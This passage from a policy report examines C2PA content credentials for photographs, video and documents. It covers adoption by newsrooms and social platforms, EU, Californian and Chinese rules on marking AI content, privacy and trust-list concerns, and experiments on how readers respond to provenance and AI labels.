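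The share had risen from 0.09% in May, but the number of images had grown from four to 15, and a couple of publishers could have caused that increase. The crawl is also not a random sample of the web. It is good evidence of what reaches a reader's browser, but not of how many signed pictures the publishers received.

Some credentials probably disappear inside newsrooms. The Japanese journalist 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, describes a broadcasters' meeting in Tokyo in October. More of the photographs reaching broadcasters now carry credentials, but most video editing programs, particularly the specialised ones newsrooms use, do not support them. Archives, video servers and encoders need upgrading too. The article's advice to broadcasters includes writing C2PA support into purchasing contracts and measuring how many credentials survive each step.

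A few broadcasters have gone further. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening news bulletins every day since September 2025, and IPTC believes it was the first news provider to do this routinely. Viewers can check the signed files on a special page of its website, but few are likely to visit it unless they already have doubts.

Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, began a public test of content credentials on photographs in the summer of 2026. Readers of its website can click a "cr" mark to see where a picture came from and how it was edited. Suspilne plans to add audio and video. It says its developers had to build the technology into the editorial process so that users would not need to understand cryptography.

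The project also shows how much help a newsroom may need. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two cameras and for the services that transfer and process the pictures. BBC engineers and a volunteer mentor from the Content Authenticity Initiative supported the work, and the certificate company SSL.com supplied its certificates free. The British Foreign Office provided part of the charity's money, according to CEETV's *BBC* (2026). With only two such cameras to cover the war, most of Suspilne's pictures will presumably still come from equipment that does not sign them. Suspilne's own signature on those pictures can show only that it published them.

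The British government announced its own trial on October 6, 2026. According to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, the government would sign some digital content over the following weeks so that the public, journalists and fact-checkers could confirm that it came from an official source. The government has not yet published results.

To check a file, people have to upload it to a tool such as Adobe's Inspect. Journalists may do this, but most people who see a fake ministerial announcement on their phones will not. They also have no reason to be suspicious of a missing credential unless they know that the real announcement would have been signed. The verified company names that browsers used to display had the same weakness.

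### Social media platforms

In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a deepfake video that carried a content credential to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where people had to click to find it. Because the test used only one video, it does not show how often platforms fail.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, has run larger tests. In its first audit, also in 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images or videos on five platforms that had all promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own AI tools.

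For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. The result also depended on the device used for the upload. Some failures began with the image generator. Meta did not seem to add content credentials to meta.ai pictures, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta used an older metadata field instead. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

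These audits are good evidence about labelling, but only for content that came from well-known generators and was posted without any attempt to hide its origin. Someone trying to deceive people would remove the metadata before posting. The audits also did not test whether platforms keep the credentials on genuine photographs, which matters more to a newspaper or an insurer.

A test of nine platforms in June 2026 came closer to answering that question. *Digital Provenance*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, attributes the test to a firm called AI Identifiers and reports that only three platforms accepted signed files automatically. On the others, the files ran into size limits, moderation procedures or old publishing systems that strip metadata. The review does not name the platforms, give the number of files or say whether the three showed the credentials to the public. The result is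 consistent with the other evidence but strengthens it only slightly.

### Invoices and company disclosures

None of these counts covers invoices, bills of lading or company accounts, and there seems to be no public example of a bank or large buyer that requires content credentials on them. Businesses have been able to sign PDFs for decades, but most suppliers don't bother because their customers pay unsigned invoices. Some governments have tackled the problem differently. Since 2019 Italy has made most companies send domestic invoices through the tax authority's exchange, so an Italian clerk should already be suspicious of such an invoice if it arrives only by email.

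C2PA's supporters have promoted it for financial disclosures. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the April 2026 security analysis, advises against relying on it for this purpose until C2PA requires strict revocation checks, ties timestamps securely to the content and submits certified products to independent audits. The advice seems right because traders care about the exact minute a company publishes its results, and the researchers replaced a credential's timestamp without any warning from the validators.

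Listed companies also need credentials less than newspapers do, because they publish results through filing systems and news services that check who is submitting them. Those checks can fail, as they did in 2000, when the man behind the Emulex hoax got his false press release onto a news wire where he had once worked. A content credential could be a useful extra check in such a case, as long as nobody relied on it alone.

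### What the law requires

Lawmakers have concentrated on AI-made content. The main duties in three large jurisdictions are as follows.

| Law | Who has to act | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 50 | Providers of AI generators | Put machine-readable marks on their output | August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, article 50 | Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | August 2, 2026 |
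| California AI Transparency Act | AI generators with over 1 million monthly users | Add hidden marks, offer visible labels and provide a free detection tool | August 2, 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Detect and show provenance data, and not knowingly strip it | January 1, 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Offer users provenance marks on new devices | January 1, 2028 |
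| China's labelling measures | AI services and online platforms | Add visible labels and metadata, and check uploads for them | September 1, 2025 |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires marks on AI-generated content to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. It does not require C2PA. The Act's preamble lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, fingerprints and logs as possible techniques. The duty applies to the company that offers the finished app or website, even if someone else developed the model, and open-source systems are not exempt. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

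The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act have caused some confusion about dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced its approval of the changes on June 16. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), they delayed most rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2, 2027 but left the date for article 50 at August 2, 2026. *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* (Daws, 2026) confirmed in August that the article had taken effect, but BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gave the date as December 2, 2026. The dates probably differ because generators already on the market in August had until December to add machine-readable marks, while newer ones had to comply at once.

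A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply. One working group covered how companies that make generators should mark and detect AI content, and another covered the labels people see on deepfakes and some AI-written text. Drafts of the code called for combining signed metadata with a watermark in generators' output, which is close to what C2PA recommends. The rules cover text as well as pictures. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text written by its Claude models.

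Article 50 does not require social networks to preserve any of these marks. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists deepfake labels among the measures the largest platforms may have to take against serious risks, but this is much looser than a ban on removing the marks.

**California.** The state passed its law in 2024. An October 2025 amendment moved the start date for AI generators from January to August 2026 and added the duties for platforms and device makers. The platform rule matters most for content credentials because it covers provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, in practice mostly C2PA, whether the data comes from cameras or AI tools. If California enforces the rule, Indicator's next audits should have very different results. An AI company that breaks the law can face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately.

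**China** began earlier and gives platforms a more active role. AI services must add labels that people can see or hear, and must also write the provider's name or code and a reference number into the file's metadata. Platforms then check uploads and sort them:

1. If the metadata identifies the file as AI-made, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
2. If the metadata does not, but the user declares that it is, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
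3. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects other signs of AI, it labels the file as suspected AI content.

The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. China uses its own metadata format, so a C2PA validator would not normally treat the metadata as a credential.

A criminal can ignore all three laws by running a downloaded model on a private computer. The laws also do little to help people prove that something is real. California will require camera makers to offer signing as an option, but nobody has to sign a genuine photograph, a press release or an invoice.

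### Who pays and who benefits

A newspaper that adopts content credentials has to buy certificates, replace software and train staff. Most of the benefit goes to readers, who avoid being fooled, and to other publishers, whose genuine pictures become easier to believe. The newspaper gains mainly if its readers can see the credentials, which depends on whether platforms display them.

Suppose content credentials cost a publisher £100,000 a year and would bring in £300,000 if its whole audience could see them. Adopting them is then worthwhile only if more than a third of the audience can see them. Platforms face a similar calculation, because a button that displays credentials is of little use when almost no pictures have them. As with deposits in a bank, there are two stable outcomes, since everyone joins if they expect others to and waits if they don't.

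Most companies have so far waited to adopt content credentials. Camera makers told PetaPixel in 2025 that they were waiting for publishers, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support the credentials. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. He probably underestimates the work of updating old publishing systems, but these platforms are among the richest companies in the world.

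AI companies have mixed motives for marking the images their tools generate. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that customers often want images with no sign of AI, which discourages marking. But companies that train models want to recognise AI images, because training on them can make later models worse. Marking is also relatively easy, since one company controls the whole process. This may explain why so many of the signed images found online are synthetic, even though Project Origin set out to protect real news.

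The deadlock could also end without legislation. A large insurer or news agency could refuse unsigned pictures from its regular suppliers, and broadcasters could buy only equipment that supports credentials. Platforms could also reward signatures, and Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, imagines that they will soon flag or prioritise files with a verified origin. This would give publishers a strong reason to sign, but at present it would disadvantage nearly everyone else. Such a rule would have favoured at most 15 of the pictures in IPTC's crawl and demoted more than 6,800.

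### Privacy

The human rights organisation WITNESS helped develop C2PA and supports rules on AI transparency, but it warns that the same technology could expose the people who use it. Its July 2026 report on surveillance risks, which about thirty experts reviewed, sets out seven scenarios. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes one in which a documentary filmmaker enters her name and email address when she installs her editing software, which by default attaches them to every file she exports. Months later she films a confrontation between managers and workers and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

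Someone who never signs with a name can still be at risk. A government could collect months of an activist's published photographs and use the recorded times, places and device details to work out who took them and where that person goes. Checking a credential can also leave a record of who viewed the file.

The most serious danger is that a state could make identification compulsory. A government could require journalists to register before their work can carry a verified credential, which WITNESS says would need no change to the standard. WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) calls for red lines and safeguards before harm occurs.

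C2PA can reply that its standard does not require anyone to give a name, and that software can delete a location without breaking the signature. A program would prevent the filmmaker's accident if it left her name out unless she chose to add it, and showed her exactly what she was about to publish. California's law already separates personal provenance data from information about the device or system, and forbids the compulsory detection tools from revealing the personal data. Gregory, who leads WITNESS, praises Apple's Reference Image for keeping trust in an image separate from the photographer's identity. Developers quoted by InfoQ objected that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud service.

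None of this would stop a government from demanding names. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* acknowledges that governments could use laws to misuse the system and force journalists to identify themselves. A credential would give a repressive state signed evidence of who took a photograph, and the state could present the identification requirement as a measure against deepfakes. WITNESS's scenarios are hypothetical, and such a state has other ways to find a photographer, but the risk is a good reason for lawmakers to forbid compulsory identification in the same laws that require marks.

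The conflict is much weaker in commerce. A supplier wants its customer to know who sent an invoice, and the clerk handling it would have no use for a signature without a name.

### Who controls the trust list

C2PA decides which certificate authorities go on its main trust list, and the technology and media companies on its steering committee guide its work. Critics worry that a few large companies will therefore decide whose pictures look trustworthy. In its own assessment, C2PA acknowledges that it may be hard to get niche tools onto the list and that the cost of software may exclude marginalised people.

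C2PA (2025) replies that websites and signed PDFs have long depended on similar lists. Someone must also be able to exclude a careless issuer, as browsers did with DigiNotar. C2PA lets organisations extend its list for their own systems, and IPTC keeps a separate list of verified news publishers and arranges certificates for them.

This only partly answers the objection. A bank can add its suppliers' certificates to its own software, and that may be all it needs. But a small news site gains little from a private list that YouTube or Instagram does not use. The Chanzo, a Tanzanian outlet, has faced brand impersonators and old videos that recirculate during crises, according to Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #91 Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2pa Technology*. It has as much reason as a European broadcaster to sign its work, but less money to do so. Grants and free certificates solved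 that problem for Suspilne. C2PA or the large platforms could offer the same to small newsrooms, at a cost that would be trivial for companies of their size.

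## How people respond to provenance labels

A free certificate is of little use to a small newsroom unless readers respond to the credentials it produces. They might notice the label, trust the picture or its publisher more, or get better at telling true from false. Trust can rise without any improvement in judgement, though researchers often treat a rise in trust as a success. Suppose readers see equal numbers of true and false posts, and believe 70% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. They judge 70% of the posts correctly. If a label raises those figures to 80% and 40%, readers believe more posts but still judge only 70% correctly.

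### Noticing the label

The News Provenance Project, a New York Times experiment that began in 2019, studied how people judge news photographs in a social media feed. Its researchers saw "a tendency to accept almost all images at first glance", according to Nieman Lab. People who doubted a post were usually reacting to a slanted caption or headline rather than suspecting that someone had edited the picture. Readers who don't doubt a picture have little reason to open a panel about its history. Web users likewise took little notice of the verified company names that browsers used to display.

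In most experiments on labels, participants are paid to look at a page where the label is easy to see, so the results cannot show how often readers would ordinarily notice it. They show the label's effect on people who have seen it, which is probably larger than its effect on the average reader.

### Trust in the publisher

Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, tested content credentials on 6,114 adults in late 2024 (2,053 in the United States, 2,044 in Britain and 2,017 in Norway). Each participant saw previews of six news articles, three from a highly trusted outlet in their country and three from a less trusted one. The pairs were CBS News and HuffPost in the United States, BBC News and The Sun in Britain, and NRK and ABC Nyheter in Norway. For each outlet, the researchers randomly chose how much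 provenance information to show under the pictures. Participants then gave ratings on seven-point scales.

| Shown under the picture | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images | Clarity about the image and its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.91 | 4.06 | 3.12 |
| Content Credentials logo | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source, date, place and a note on edits | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full details, including how the outlet verified the picture | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

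The half-point gain from the fullest label is useful but modest. It is about half the gap between the more and less trusted outlets, which was about one point. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more from the labels. The researchers found no sign that the effect on trust depended on age, gender or politics.

The logo had the smallest effect, and in the United States it did not raise trust at all. This matters because newsrooms have preferred small labels that readers can expand. If 5% of readers opened the full panel and the other 95% saw only the logo, the average gain in trust would be

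0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.13 ≈ 0.15 points,

and this assumes that everybody notices the logo.

The experiment cannot show whether content credentials help people spot fakes, because every picture was a genuine stock or editorial image. The researchers made up some details of a picture's origin when the real ones were not public, and they used the same placeholder text about edits throughout, but trust still rose. Participants could not check the details, so a forger who displayed an equally detailed panel would probably have gained trust too.

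The articles were mostly about economics and finance, and participants could not choose what to read, as people can on a news site. Some of the funding came through Project Reynir, which promotes C2PA in Norwegian newsrooms. The study used a large random sample, so it is still good evidence that detailed labels raise trust in the short term among people who read them.

### The BBC's trials

Trattner and colleagues cite a BBC study in which content credentials increased trust among 83% of participants, and 96% considered them useful. But *Media Provenance* (Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues), a paper by BBC staff and Norwegian partners, describes the effect found in the BBC's research as "primarily neutral", with some signs of increased trust.

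The two results may measure different things. The 83% figure shows how many people's trust increased, but not by how much. If it is based on self-reports, many people may have politely agreed that a helpful-looking feature had helped. The figure also depends on who was asked. When the BBC tried content credentials on its live news site, it collected feedback from readers who interacted with the label. Suppose 100,000 people read an article, 1,000 open the panel and 100 of them answer a question about it. If 83 say they trust the picture more, the BBC has learned very little about the other 99,900 readers.

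The BBC's earlier research included a survey of 200 people. According to Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*, two BBC researchers told a conference that provenance details significantly increased trust among people who did not use the BBC, but had a neutral effect on existing users, who already trusted it. Trattner and colleagues used a much larger sample and found that labels helped an outlet's images slightly more among its regular users.

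Without provenance details, people in the BBC survey trusted pictures sent in by the public most and editorial photographs least, even though pictures from the public are the ones BBC journalists most need to verify by hand. Adding the details brought trust in all three types of picture, including stock images, to about the same level.

### Honest pictures with faulty credentials

An earlier experiment showed that credentials can also lower trust in honest material. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) gave 595 people in the United States and Britain a Twitter-like feed. Participants rated each picture or video from 1 to 5, then rated everything again after provenance panels were added. For about half the participants, the panels marked some credentials as incomplete or invalid.

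The panels worked well against deceptive composites. When a panel revealed that someone had combined several images, agreement with the false claim fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points. But posts with true claims suffered if their credentials had a fault:

| Credential on a post with a true claim | Change in trust | Change in agreement with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 |
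| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 |

Participants seem to have treated a fault in the record as a reason to doubt the picture, though faults can have innocent causes, such as an editing program that doesn't support the standard or an expired certificate. Changing the label's design, or calling it "Content History" instead of "Content Credentials", made no detectable difference.

Every participant saw the plain feed first, so some of the change could come from looking twice. That probably doesn't explain the fall in trust, because trust in true posts with normal credentials rose slightly under the same procedure. Three of the five researchers worked for Adobe or the BBC, both of which helped found C2PA, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

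### "Made with AI" and "false"

An AI label on an image describes how the image was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether people make this distinction. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a false claim. One group saw no labels, one saw correct "AI-Generated" labels, and one saw labeling that was deliberately wrong on a third of the posts.

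| Effect of labels on correct answers | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI image | Slightly more correct | Fewer correct |
| Human-made image | Fewer correct | No clear change |

Labeling AI images had a small benefit. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But they also became more likely to believe false claims shown with real photographs, such as a claim about an unknown species at Chernobyl.

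The researchers measured how well people told true from false overall with a score called *d′* ("d-prime"), which separates this skill from a general tendency to answer "true" or "false". Someone who is guessing scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person with no tendency toward either answer, these scores correspond to getting about 59% and 58% of the answers right. The drop barely reached statistical significance, so the safest conclusion is that the labels did not help.

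Reading "AI-generated" as "false" is a serious problem in commerce, because honest suppliers use AI too. A buyer who does this will distrust a supplier who used AI to tidy up a product photograph, but feel reassured by one who sends a real photograph of someone else's warehouse and presents it as their own.

The same confusion occurs with text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a representative British sample thought the same article less accurate if it carried an AI label. But doubting a text does not necessarily protect people from its influence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages on four policy questions, including geoengineering and drug imports, and found them no less persuasive when readers were told that AI had written them.

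Labels that directly address whether content is true do better. For *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026), Ofcom, the British communications regulator, showed 6,000 adults a simulated feed of ten true posts and five false ones. For some participants, each false post carried a warning that fact-checkers or AI had flagged it as fake. These warnings improved people's judgement and did not make them doubt the true posts. A short quiz beforehand on spotting false content helped more than the warnings did, even though it didn't cover the particular posts. The best combination of quiz, reminder and fact-checkers' label raised scores on the false posts by about 19%. The test favoured the warnings, because they were always right and appeared on every false post.

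More detail about how AI was used might reduce the confusion. LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, built a feed that shows which parts of a picture AI changed and why, and the creator's record of past disclosures. Fifteen viewers tried it on posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used the extra information, but approving of a disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust the picture. That is arguably the right response, since a creator can be honest about how they made a picture of something that never happened.

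### What a missing label means

As with company names in browsers, how much a viewer can learn from a missing content credential depends on how many genuine photographs have one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs are fake, and none of the fakes has a trusted credential.

| Share of genuine photographs with a credential | Genuine photographs without one | Fakes without one | Chance that a photograph without one is fake |
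|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 891 | 100 | 10.1% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18.2% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69.0% |

Before looking for a credential, the viewer knows only that 10% of the photographs are fake. At 1% coverage, finding no credential barely changes the chance that a photograph is fake. At 95% coverage, it raises that chance to 69%, though the figure would be much lower if fakes were rarer.

Actual coverage is much closer to the top row, so for now viewers should ignore a missing credential on most pictures. The exception is a picture attributed to a source that signs everything it publishes, when it is viewed on a website that preserves the signatures.

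As a side effect, AI labels can make unlabelled pictures seem more genuine. This resembles the "implied truth effect" from research on fact-checking, in which people believe unflagged stories more because others carry a warning. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether labelling some AI images makes people more likely to believe unlabelled images. They showed 877 German Instagram users six real images and six that AI had made or altered, and asked whether the events had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The labels reduced belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in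 unlabelled images by about 0.05.

That rise is welcome for a real photograph but harmful for a fake that the platform missed. If a platform labels a share *s* of its fakes, and the two effects stay the same size, labelling reduces average belief in fakes whenever

*s* × 0.27 > (1 − *s*) × 0.054, that is, whenever *s* is more than about 17%.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that four large platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on sensitive topics. At that rate, average belief in fakes would fall by only about 0.05 standard deviations, a fifth of what complete labelling would achieve. The side effect could also grow as labels become more common and people rely on them more. The experiment's participants were young, with an average age of 31. They saw only 12 posts, so the experiment can't show the effects of months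 of use.

### Evidence from live platforms

There seems to be no published randomised trial of content credentials on a live social media platform. Part of the reason is that outside researchers can post, reply, send messages or buy adverts on closed platforms but have little control over who sees what, as *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out. The platforms could run a trial themselves by showing credentials to a random half of their users. A news publisher could do the same on its own website, which would be far more informative than asking the readers who open the panel.

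The closest evidence from live platforms is about AI disclosures and measures engagement, not belief. In *Made with AI* (2025), Carney, Riveros and Tully analysed behaviour on TikTok after the platform introduced the disclosures, and ran six experiments. They found that disclosures reduced engagement, mainly because viewers felt less connected to the creator and thought the creator had made less effort. Concerns about manipulation did not explain the drop. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes a similar drop for identical content, though the drop was smaller when the label said that AI had only enhanced the content.

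This gives creators a reason to hide their use of AI. One creator whom LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed did not disclose using AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout, worried that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. If honest creators stop disclosing minor edits, more AI content will circulate without a label and gain any credibility that comes from not having one.

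### Checks made by machines

An automatic check avoids several of these problems, because nobody has to notice or interpret a label. Suppose fraudsters send an insurer 1,000 altered photographs, and a warning appears beside each one. If staff notice half of the warnings, understand 60% of those, and act on 70% of the ones they understand, they stop

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 210 photographs.

Software that holds every file that fails a check would stop all 1,000. These percentages are invented, but each step that depends on a person lets some forgeries through.

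Software can also respond differently to different faults. A claims system could request the original file from the customer if the credential was incomplete, and hold the claim if the picture did not match its hash.

Rejecting files with no credential, like rejecting unsigned phone calls, is practical only once nearly all honest senders sign. An insurer can get more of its own customers to sign their pictures by providing an app that does it for them. If 95% of honest customers use the app, staff need to examine only the remaining 5% and the suspicious cases.

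Automatic checks have the same weaknesses as the validator they use, which may not look for revoked certificates, for example. They also cannot determine whether an edit matters. A program may record that AI removed an object from a warehouse photograph, but somebody has to look at the picture to see whether the object was a lamp post or a pallet of damaged pumps.
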